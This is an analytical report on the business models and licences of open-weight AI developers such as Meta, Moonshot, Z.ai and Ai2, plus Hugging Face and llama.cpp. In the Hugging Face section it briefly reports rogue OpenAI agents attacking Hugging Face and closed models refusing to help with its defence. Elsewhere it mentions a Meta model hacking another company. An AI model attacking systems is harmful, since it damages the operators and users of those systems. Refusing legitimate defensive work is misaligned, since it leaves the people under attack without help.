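Meta gave LLaMA to researchers in February 2023 under a non-commercial licence. In July it released Llama 2 for "research and commercial use" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not expect much revenue from the models soon, but wanted to build generative AI into all of Meta's products.

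The first LLaMA release seems to have attracted the outside work that Habibi's argument relies on. He compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on the code-sharing site GitHub with that of 4,800 programmers outside AI. After the release, the researchers' activity rose by an estimated 40% to 140% relative to the programmers'. Some of this increase may have had other causes, since language-model research was booming anyway and OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than three weeks later. But data that stop before the GPT-4 launch still show a smaller increase. Habibi did not measure how much of this work improved Meta's own models.

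Zuckerberg argued for openness in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Meta needed the best technology without "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem" (quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*). Years of building apps under Apple's rules were a major reason for this concern, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'*. Zuckerberg also argued that releasing models did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling AI was not its business. He added that competition was so strong that publishing any one model did not give away "a massive advantage" (quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*).

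The letter also argued that open models would benefit the public by spreading power more widely. It said they would be safer too, because governments and institutions with more compute could keep bad actors with less compute in check. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) noted that skeptics thought the real reason was that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the market with a free model.

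Meta's openness depended on conditions that could change, judging by both the doubters' arguments and Zuckerberg's own business reasons. Meta had no sales of model access to lose, had no large lead to protect, and was its own main customer. Xu and colleagues find that a developer chooses maximum openness when it owns its customer and requires that customer to use its model, because the customer cannot leave for a rival.

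By July 2025, Zuckerberg was warning that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society" (Fortune, 2025). He said Meta would continue to open some of its work, but Engadget thought he was preparing for a less open future. Critics had alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions, and Meta was rebuilding its AI division. In June it had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work.

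Meta released the new division's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without its weights. The model scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, placing it fourth behind two leaders at 57, according to *Life After Llama*. It was weaker in coding. Meta put the model in its own apps and offered selected partners a preview of a paid service. Its developer site now sells access to its models and subscriptions to a coding product, Muse Code, so releasing weights could now reduce its sales. Zuckerberg said at the launch that the Muse family would later include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

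On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop. Meta made them by distilling Muse Spark, according to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026). It also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, "in coming weeks" (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

On the same day, Zuckerberg published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay arguing that safety depends on a balance of power. He wrote that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but that justice would be fairer if everyone had one. He applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity and argued that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to keep powerful models for themselves. He opposed restrictions on foreign open models and wanted American ones to be the world's best, which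 he said required fewer limits on distillation and training data. He also gave Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

The argument is weaker for threats where defence is harder than attack. Zuckerberg was more cautious about biological and chemical weapons, and said Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge. Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that his essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

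The essay also suits Meta's interests. PPC Land observed that it never mentions advertising, which brings in $59.36 billion a quarter and pays for Meta's compute. Companies that make their money selling access to models would lose more than Meta would if strong models were free. Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Zuckerberg had also changed his view of what a company gives away by releasing a model. In the essay he called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", which is hard to reconcile with his 2024 argument unless a company sells a model for a while before opening it.

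Meta did roughly that when it published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, more than nine weeks after promising them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which the model uses 42 billion for each token. Hosts including Together AI and Fireworks AI offered it from the first day. Meta gave it extra safety training because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. Its licence has "limited commercial terms", which let many developers, though not all, use the model for free. Meta did not originally intend to sell Llama, but by the time it released Muse Spark Open it had a paid service to protect. The new model's licence is closer to those of Amazon's Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

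Meta has not returned to opening everything. In September, Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" for labs to train more advanced models without releasing them, but he added that Meta also does some closed work (The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*).

### OpenAI from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, when people used language models mainly for research and there was little market for access. GPT-3, a year later, was far better than any open model, and OpenAI kept its weights private and sold access. Habibi treats this as an example of his threshold. OpenAI gave a different reason, saying by 2023 that openness was "just not wise". The two explanations are hard to separate, because a more capable model is both more valuable to sell and more dangerous if misused.

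In August 2025, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models but kept its flagship models closed. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 were already available for free, so OpenAI probably could not have charged much for models of that class. Customers who wanted something better still had to pay for OpenAI's closed models.

### Do followers open and leaders close?

Some prominent cases, but not all, fit the common claim that companies open their models when they are behind and close them when they lead.

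| Model | Position at release | Weights | Fits the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Among the best of its time | Open | No |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | Far ahead of open models | Closed | Yes |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | Well behind GPT-4 | Open | Yes |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Behind OpenAI's flagship models | Open | Yes for the model, no for the company |
| Muse Spark (Meta, April 2026) | Fourth on the Artificial Analysis index | Closed | No |
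| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, July 2026) | Third on the same index | Open, custom licence | No |
| Ergo (Amazon, December 2026) | Behind GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 | Open | Yes |

The claim describes individual models better than it describes companies. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) lists Google and OpenAI among the developers that release mostly closed models but have also released open ones. Both companies are leaders, and they open only models that compete weakly with what they sell.

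Muse Spark is a partial exception. It trailed the best closed models but may still have led the open ones, which is the lead that matters in Habibi's analysis. Meta also hoped to catch up and to sell access. The start-up Cohere is a clearer exception, because it has kept most of its models closed without ever having the best one. It has no advertising or cloud business that would benefit from free models, so it needs revenue from access even when it is behind.

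Keeping models closed may also help companies become leaders, because selling access pays for training.

Kimi K3 is the hardest case to explain. Independent testers rated it close to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 when it came out, and its developer, Moonshot, has no large cloud or advertising business to pay for a model it gives away. The licence protects some of Moonshot's income by requiring large hosts to negotiate with the company, but a company that cared only about the next year's sales would probably have kept the weights private.

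## How independent laboratories try to live on open weights

Several laboratories publish models without a larger business to pay for them, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax in China, Mistral in France, and Reflection and Thinking Machines in the United States. They sell access to their models, or services built on them, in competition with anyone who downloads the weights. Z.ai and MiniMax, which publish accounts, still spend far more than they earn, and investors pay the difference.

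Keeping the weights private would not necessarily earn such companies more. Graham and Xu recount in *Kimi's Tightrope* that Moonshot's first model was closed and did so poorly that the company opened its successors. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found its open models good and cheap for coding. An unknown laboratory has little revenue from paid access to lose, and a release can attract new customers and investors.

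### Revenue, losses and investors

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) and The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) report their results for the first half of the year. The figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek are less certain because they come from unnamed people quoted in two Straits Times articles, *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) and *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say* (2026).

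| Laboratory | Revenue | Loss | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $142 million in the first half of 2026; $1.6 billion recurring in August | $308 million in the first half | Listed; worth $66 billion in September |
| MiniMax | $117 million in the first half of 2026; $800 million recurring in August | Adjusted loss more than doubled | Listed |
| Moonshot | $300 million recurring in June | Not published | Private; valued at about $50 billion |
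| DeepSeek | Not published | Not published | Private; valued at about $74 billion |

Annual recurring revenue is roughly the latest month's income from subscriptions and regular customers, multiplied by twelve. It can far exceed actual revenue when a company is growing fast. Z.ai's August figure works out to about $133 million a month, nearly as much as the company earned in the first half of the year. Anthropic's annual rate in July was still about 40 times higher than Z.ai's, at $65 billion.

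For years Z.ai mainly installed models on the premises of governments and companies, according to KrASIA. Income from these installations fell by a fifth in the first half of 2026, while API sales grew 28-fold and reached 86.5% of revenue. Running models for API customers takes a lot of chips. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* reports that Z.ai's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, fell from 50% to 26.4%.

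Z.ai made a gross profit of 252 million yuan in six months, which doesn't fit the account in Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay*. Drawing on the New York Times, the article describes Chinese developers as charging so little that each new user adds to their losses. But Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development. At the same margin, it would need revenue of about 8.1 billion yuan every six months to cover the research, 8.5 times what it had. At August's rate, recurring revenue over six months would be about two-thirds of the required amount.

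That calculation optimistically assumes that research spending and the margin will stay where they are. Z.ai has started work on a larger model, and its competitors are cutting prices. First-half revenue was about 30% below analysts' expectations, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026). J.P. Morgan's analysts forecast an adjusted profit by 2028.

The other laboratories have made different choices about what to charge for. DeepSeek publishes under the MIT licence and collects nothing from hosts. It grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose profits paid for its early research, so it could put off seeking income for longer than most. Mistral puts conditions on the commercial use of some models, which lets it sell licences for those. Reflection launched its open model with more than 40 partners, including AWS and Microsoft, PYMNTS reports, and is aiming at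 companies that want to run a model on their own servers.

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, offers what the essay *Open Weight Durability* calls "post-training as a service". Customers pay the company to train a model further for their own purposes. People who download the weights for free don't get this service, although other companies can offer it on the same weights. The essay describes the idea favorably but expresses doubt that anyone yet knows whether it can be profitable.

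### Kimi K3 from launch to listing

Moonshot sells subscriptions to its chatbot, access for businesses and an AI agent called Kimi Work. Its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026, a month after it released Kimi K2.5, and reached $200 million in April. It was already short of chips. Some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars in spending, or to guarantee it with prepayments, in return for priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026).

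Kimi K3 went on sale on 16 July, only through Moonshot. Its price of $3 for input and $15 for output was close to that of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models and high for a Chinese model. By 20 July, Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). It published the weights on 27 July as promised, with a 47-page technical report that included details of how to run the model efficiently.

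Investors responded quickly. In July, Moonshot was raising money at a valuation of more than $30 billion. By September its valuation was $50 billion, and it had confidentially applied to list in Hong Kong, where it hoped to raise $3 billion. It had already raised more than $5.5 billion from investors including Alibaba and Tencent, both of which own large cloud businesses. The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the funding round has closed and that Moonshot is aiming to list in the first quarter of 2027.

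### Hosts as distributors and competitors

Moonshot gave its model away in the same month that customers were queuing to pay for it. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told Krywko that publishing the weights lets a laboratory use "all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. Moonshot could not buy enough chips to serve everyone, partly because of US export controls, but American and European hosts already had them. Some customers who would never send sensitive data to a Chinese company might still use its model on an American cloud.

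The same hosts also take customers who would have paid Moonshot. In an invented example, a million tokens sell for $3 and cost $1 to produce, and hosts pay the developer 20% of their revenue. The developer earns $2 on each million tokens it sells itself and $0.60 on each million a host sells. It therefore gains from having hosts as long as it would have made fewer than 30% of their sales itself. The fee also raises a host's break-even price from $1 to $1.25, so hosts cannot undercut the developer by as much.

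Hosts take almost no sales from a developer that has no spare chips, because it could not have served their customers anyway. Moonshot was roughly in this position in July. If it buys more chips with the money from its listing, it will lose more sales to each host. Under a permissive licence, hosts pay the developer no fee, so it depends entirely on indirect benefits such as publicity.

Moonshot is trying to collect such fees. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft International said in July that it had a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot, according to Outlook Business. Moonshot has also held talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which could lead to the first large such agreement between a Chinese AI developer and a major American cloud company. A fee on hosts' sales may also help explain why Moonshot's technical report is so detailed, since Moonshot earns more if hosts can run Kimi K3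 cheaply and sell more of it.

Graham and Xu point out that an American cloud company can download a model under the MIT licence without dealing with its developer, but to sell Kimi K3 it must sign a contract with Moonshot, a Chinese company. The US government could forbid that contract. US officials accuse Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips and of distilling Anthropic's models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he might add it to a trade blacklist. Moonshot disputes that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

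### What the revenue gates require

Moonshot's right to charge hosts comes from a revenue gate, a licence clause that requires companies above a set revenue to seek a separate agreement. Kimi K2, from July 2025, had no such clause, and its only addition to the MIT licence was that very large products had to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). Four well-known models of 2026 have revenue-based licence conditions, although GLM-5.3's requires a security review rather than a commercial agreement.

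| Model | Who is covered | Threshold | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models | $20 million in any 12 months, counting the whole corporate group | Sign an agreement before any commercial use |
| MiniMax M3 | All commercial users | $20 million a year from the products that use the model | Get written authorisation; below the threshold, send one notice |
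| GLM-5.3 | Companies that sell access to models | $10 billion in any 12 months, counting the whole corporate group | Pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use |
| Muse Spark Open | Companies that offer the model through an API or similar service | $20 million in the past 12 months, counting affiliates | Notify Meta and sign a commercial licence |

The terms for Muse Spark Open come from Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, and those for GLM-5.3 from noze's *GLM-5.3*.

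A hosting company with $50 million in revenue, of which only $1 million comes from the model in question, would need an agreement for Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open, because all of its revenue counts. For MiniMax M3 it would only have to send a notice and display "Built with MiniMax M3", and for GLM-5.3 it would have no extra duties.

Suppose a start-up earns $100 million a year from a coding assistant and doesn't give customers direct access to the underlying model. It can build on Kimi K3 without an agreement because Moonshot AI excludes such products from its definition of "Model as a Service". MiniMax doesn't exclude them, so the start-up would need written authorisation to use its model. Moonshot and Meta charge companies that resell their models, while MiniMax also wants some control over successful products built on its model. MiniMax's licence prohibits military use too.

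Graham and Xu call Moonshot's $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot does exempt marketplaces that only pass requests to other hosts, and customers who use Kimi K3 through a Moonshot-certified partner.

Z.ai's threshold is 500 times higher and applies only to very large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The licence requires no payment, and Z.ai says its concern is GLM-5.3's hacking ability. However, Z.ai decides what the review covers, and it is also considering revenue-sharing agreements with global clouds. The review could strengthen its position in those negotiations, whether or not Z.ai intended that.

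These clauses work only if companies obey them. Lambert observes that the branding requirements have largely "never stuck". A revenue gate may be easier to enforce, because large cloud providers advertise the models they host and have lawyers who review licences.

### Selling first and publishing later

A developer can also keep some of a model's value by selling access for a while before publishing the weights. RedMonk finds that early delays were mostly for safety reviews, but today's are more often commercial and seem to be getting longer. When American developers publish weights at all, they have often taken 100 days or more, compared with 10 to 14 days for Chinese developers. Meta's delays went from none for Llama 2 to 96 days for a Llama 3.1 model, and the company never published the weights of a later model, Behemoth.

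Recent Chinese releases fit this range. Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3 and 12 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai waited 11 days with GLM-5.3, three fewer than planned, but for a different reason. It said it needed the time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Withholding a model's weights for only 11 days protects little income. Kimi K3 was Moonshot's newest model for 99 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro replaced it, so Moonshot was its only seller for about a ninth of that time, and it turned away new subscribers for part of those 11 days. A 100-day delay would have lasted until after the successor was on sale. Meta similarly published Muse Spark Open in October, shortly after launching a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder (TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).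 Long delays are not universal in the United States, though, as Amazon published Ergo's weights at launch.

### Are open weights closing up?

Some observers think this business model cannot last. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, argues that training is getting more expensive, that the developers are not charities, and that their terms are already tightening. The evidence includes Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed, Alibaba's habit of offering new models first or only through its API, and a branding clause in the licence for Kimi K2.6. Alderson fears that a few companies could eventually raise prices without worrying about a cheap alternative.

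Parts of this evidence are weak. The branding clause was not new, since Kimi K2 already had one, and Meta has since returned to publishing weights. MiniMax has relaxed its terms, from prohibiting all commercial use of M2.7 without permission to letting smaller companies use M3 commercially after sending a notice. Alderson also acknowledges that DeepSeek has become more permissive. The licences for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 support the argument better, because both developers had published earlier models on easier terms.

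*Open Weight Durability* argues that open models almost certainly don't pay for themselves at any company, and that companies release them because of temporary conditions: too much investment in AI, the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic, the prestige of openness, and light regulation. Companies also used to publish weights to get free improvements from outside developers, but most models now work with the same software, so those improvements help competitors just as much. The author predicts that a Chinese laboratory would stop publishing its weights if its models beat Claude and GPT.

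Kimi K3.1 Pro is a partial test of that prediction. In Moonshot's own tests, it scored 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 67.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. It also beat Astra in coding and came within a point of Opus 5.5. Moonshot still published the weights, on the same licence conditions as Kimi K3, and set the API price one-third lower. But the model led on only some tests, and Moonshot might act differently if it had the best model overall.

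*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would run into funding difficulties first, possibly before the end of the year, with effects on their models three to nine months later. Moonshot's rising valuation is so far evidence against this. But by the end of August, Z.ai's shares had fallen about 60% from their June peak. Z.ai can still sell new shares to fund research, but each one now raises less money.

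Releases have continued. Besides the models from Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and Amazon, Mistral has released Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, and Thinking Machines has followed its first model, Inkling, with Inkling 2 Small. Lambert (2026) discussed Inkling 2 Small in December in *Podcast #21*. Like Alibaba with Qwen 3.8-Max, Z.ai released its smaller model on less restrictive terms. GLM-5.3-Flash, less than half the size of GLM-5.3, has the plain MIT licence, and by early September people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the larger model.

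The evidence so far goes against the prediction that developers would stop publishing weights, but it supports the narrower claim that large hosts would lose free use of the biggest models. Neither outcome shows whether the independent laboratories can cover their costs. Wei Shen of Counterpoint Research told the New York Times that a stock listing can fund the next round of training but cannot by itself create lasting revenue. If money from investors ran out, Meta and Amazon could keep publishing weights because their other businesses could pay for it, but Moonshot and Z.ai would have to earn much more from access and hosting fees, spend less on training, or stop giving away their best models.

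## Universities, nonprofit institutes, foundations and shared tools

Universities and nonprofit institutes don't need to earn anything from the models they release, because governments, foundations and chip makers cover the cost. These institutions usually publish their training data and code as well as the weights, which few companies do.

Universities and nonprofit institutes release open models partly for scientific reasons. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that outsiders can test claims about a model's safety or reliability only if they have the data, code and checkpoints behind it. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) says that ETH Zurich and EPFL, the Swiss universities that lead the Apertus project, also want to teach future engineers and cover many languages and cultures. Another reason is national independence. CSCS (2026), the Swiss national supercomputing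 centre, describes the long-term goal of Apertus as a sovereign alternative to commercial models. MBZUAI called K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter model released in January 2026, a milestone for the technological sovereignty of the United Arab Emirates.

### The main model families

The scores in the table come from Xu, Turki and colleagues, who tested the larger models in four families on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. These were base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

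| Model | Who supplies money or chips | Parameters | Published | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (BigScience, 2022) | French state (supercomputer time) | 176 billion | Weights, code, much of the data | Not tested |
| Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) | Stability AI (chips) | 70 million to 12 billion | Weights, data, code, checkpoints | Not tested |
| Marin (Stanford and Open Athena) | Google (chips) | 8 and 32 billion | Weights, data, code, checkpoints | 45.3 |
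| Olmo 3 (Ai2, 2025) | Paul Allen's foundation, US National Science Foundation, Nvidia | 7 and 32 billion | Weights, data, code, checkpoints, logs | 48.0 |
| K2-V2 (Institute of Foundation Models, 2025) | Abu Dhabi, through MBZUAI | 70 billion | Weights, data, training history | 45.4 |
| K2 Horizon (same institute, 2026) | Abu Dhabi, through MBZUAI | 0.9 to 375 billion | Weights, data, code, checkpoints | Not tested |
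| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative, 2026) | Swiss state (supercomputer time) | 8 and 70 billion | Weights, data, code, checkpoints | 43.8 |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 27 billion parameters and no published training data, scored 78.0 on the same test. Some of the gap may come from the data that the Swiss and others refuse to use. The Apertus team removes web pages whose owners have opted out of AI crawling, even from collections made before the opt-out, and excludes material under restrictive licences. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapts Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, said that such limits reduce performance (quoted in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). But Nvidia publishes much of Nemotron's data, and Nemotron 3.5 scored 67.2, so openness about data cannot explain most of the difference. The amount of training probably matters more. Ai2 trained Olmo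 3 on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for the earlier Qwen 3.

Among finished assistants, the gap was much smaller in Ai2's tests from December 2025. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1% on that year's AIME, a mathematics contest, ahead of the similarly sized Qwen 3 at 70.9% and K2-V2 at 70.3%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 57.5%, behind K2-V2 at 64.0% and Qwen 3 at 67.3%. Ai2 calls its model the strongest fully open one that reasons in steps, while *K2-V2* (2025), the Abu Dhabi institute's technical report, calls its own the strongest fully open model, and each model beats the other on some tests.

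Apertus does better on multilingual tasks, which its developers emphasized. About 40% of its training data is in languages other than English. On XCOPA, a test of everyday reasoning in eleven languages including Quechua and Haitian Creole, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68.0, compared with 67.3 for Qwen3.5 and 59.5 for Olmo 3. But Qwen3.5 led by 19 points on a multilingual knowledge test.

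The canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents, including personal files from its migration office. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions but has not used it for clients, because too many of its answers went beyond the sources it was given. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that the aim is not to compete with companies' frontier models.

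### What researchers can do with the training data

Researchers still use Pythia, although it was never a good assistant. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models in many sizes on the same data and saved checkpoints during training, so others could see when an ability appeared and how it depended on size. Ai2 released a modern equivalent, Olmicro, on 30 November 2026. Its five models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and researchers can restart training from a checkpoint to try a different method.

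One study of benchmarks could not have been done with a model's weights alone. A model that has seen a benchmark's questions in training will score too well, so developers delete copies of the questions from their data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that remained in another form, such as the same programming task in different words. They needed a model's training data to do this, so they chose Olmo 3.

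They took a 1% sample of the text from the main stage of training and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes. Software turned each passage and each test question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, they collected the passages with the most similar numbers and had another language model judge whether learning to solve the passage's problem would be enough to answer the question. Every question in MBPP, a test of basic programming, had at least one disguised copy, as did 76% of the harder CodeForces problems. No standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of the copies. They also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic test, in the data for one version of Olmo 3. Ai2 has since fixed that mistake.

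Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much disguised copies can raise a score. They trained models further on data in which about four examples in 10,000 were disguised copies of questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. This is roughly the rate they estimated for real training data. Scores on other MuSR questions, which the models had not seen in any form, rose by 10 to 11 points.

This experiment needed only model weights, and it gave similar results on two versions of Qwen. The search could not have been done on Qwen, because Alibaba keeps its training data private. The search found no copies of MuSR in Olmo's data, so the 10-point rise shows how much contamination could raise a score, not how much it inflated Olmo 3's own score.

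Publishing its data puts Ai2 at a disadvantage because outsiders can find its mistakes, whereas a company that made the same mistakes with private data would probably never have to admit them.

### Budgets, staff and donated chips

Ai2 used up to 1,024 H100 chips for 56 days to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. At $2 per chip-hour, Ai2 estimates the cost at $2.75 million, about half the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3. The final run is only part of a laboratory's expenses, which also include staff and failed experiments.

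Few universities could afford even a training run the size of Olmo 3's. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) estimated that a $250,000 machine with eight H100s could train the one-billion-parameter version of Pythia in four days. The same machine would need almost 20 years to match the chip-hours used to train Olmo 3.

The gap with commercial budgets is larger still. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million over five years to build models for science. Z.ai, which is small next to OpenAI or Anthropic, spent about twice that on research and development in the first half of 2026. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire, a Seattle news site, that research on the largest open models was extraordinarily expensive and very difficult for a nonprofit to do. He added that the board was asking whether trying to keep up was the best use of donors' money.

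Hilf was explaining why Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving in March 2026. Farhadi went to Microsoft, and GeekWire found that at least nine colleagues had joined him there by May. Six of them are among the 30 core contributors listed in the Olmo 3 report. A seventh core contributor, Nathan Lambert, has left Ai2 to work independently. He judged in *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects, that fully open methods for the later stages of training were about as far behind as they had ever been and were falling further behind.

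A change in Ai2's funding was probably another reason, along with salaries and chips. Its main backer, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Paul Allen's instructions, had stopped giving it an overall annual budget and begun to fund individual proposals instead. Ai2 still builds models. It started using a new cluster near Austin in May, and in October it released Olmo-core 3, software for training larger models.

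Nonprofit developers often depend on gifts of computing time. Ai2 used LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, and chips from MosaicML for the first Olmo, according to *OLMo* (2024). Nvidia is now contributing money and equipment worth $77 million of the $152 million, Jon Peddie Research reports. The contribution also suits Nvidia's business, because scientists who build on Ai2's work are likely to need more Nvidia chips.

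Switzerland has its own supercomputer, Alps, which runs on Nvidia chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the 70-billion-parameter scale of the first Apertus model as unprecedented for academia. Engineers from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE are among the paper's co-authors. Apertus uses a significant share of the country's public computing resources, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about this.

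The Swiss also relied on a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, to criticise the smaller Apertus 1.5's answers against the project's published charter in the last stage of training. Xu, Turki and colleagues found that Apertus followed the charter better when it criticised its own answers, but it scored about 3% lower on mathematics, so they chose Qwen. MBZUAI describes K2 Think V2 as "fully sovereign" but announced it together with Cerebras, an American chip maker. These countries have each gained a model that no foreign company can withdraw and that their own engineers know how to retrain, though they would still need foreign chips to train its successor.

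### Hugging Face, the common distributor

Apertus, Olmo and the K2 models all reach users through Hugging Face, a private company. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) says the company began in 2016 with a consumer chatbot and changed direction when its free software library, transformers, became more popular. Hugging Face hosts public models and sells companies managed versions of its platform. Those sales made up most of its roughly $70 million in annual recurring revenue in 2023.

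Hugging Face's investors include Google, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and Intel. These companies compete, but all benefit from a distribution site that no rival controls. Hugging Face reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia because it did not want one dominant investor. Neutrality is good for its business, since developers might take their models elsewhere if it favoured one chip maker or cloud provider.

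Relying on one site also creates a shared weak point. RedMonk reports that when rogue OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, the company tried to get help from leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model, instead.

### A licence written for models

The MIT and Apache licences were written for software, and it is unclear how well they fit weights and data. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other shared software projects, created the OpenMDW licence for this reason, according to its *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025). RedMonk counts 19 Nvidia models under the licence, as well as models from IBM, Poolside and the Beijing institute BAAI. OpenMDW covers only the material a developer chooses to include, so a model can be released under it without being fully open.

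Dolan submitted OpenMDW version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative on the Linux Foundation's behalf on 13 August (*For Approval*, 2026). The main dispute is about when users lose their rights. Richard Fontana of Red Hat objected that a user who brings a legal claim over one item in a release could lose the rights to all the others. On his reading, a newspaper running a model under OpenMDW could lose the right to run it by suing the developer for including its articles in the accompanying training data. Pamela Chestek, a lawyer, warned that a user could lose an entire business at the licensor's whim.

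Dolan replied that the Initiative's definition of open source does not cover what may end a licence, and that the Initiative had approved licences with such clauses before. By September the discussion had passed 90 messages, and RedMonk thought these concerns might still cause the application to fail. Developers can use OpenMDW whatever the Initiative decides, but without approval the Linux Foundation will find it harder to present OpenMDW as an open-source licence.

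### Running models at home with llama.cpp

People who download weights also need a program to run them. Meta's program for LLaMA was written for an expensive Nvidia graphics chip. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which could run LLaMA on an ordinary computer's main processor.

A computer has to read a language model's weights from memory to generate each token, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. llama.cpp can store each weight in about 4 bits instead of the usual 16, with some loss of quality. A model with seven billion parameters then shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, so it fits in an ordinary computer's memory and the computer has much less to read. Popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio build on llama.cpp.

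Gerganov founded the company ggml.ai to support the work, with money from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. In February 2026 he and his core team became employees of Hugging Face. The software is still free under the MIT licence.

### Is local inference "captured"?

Lee and colleagues argue in an August 2026 study that llama.cpp has opened up local inference to people running models on their own machines, but that a few companies have gained control of its core. They examined 7,681 changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026, and identified the contributors' employers where they could.

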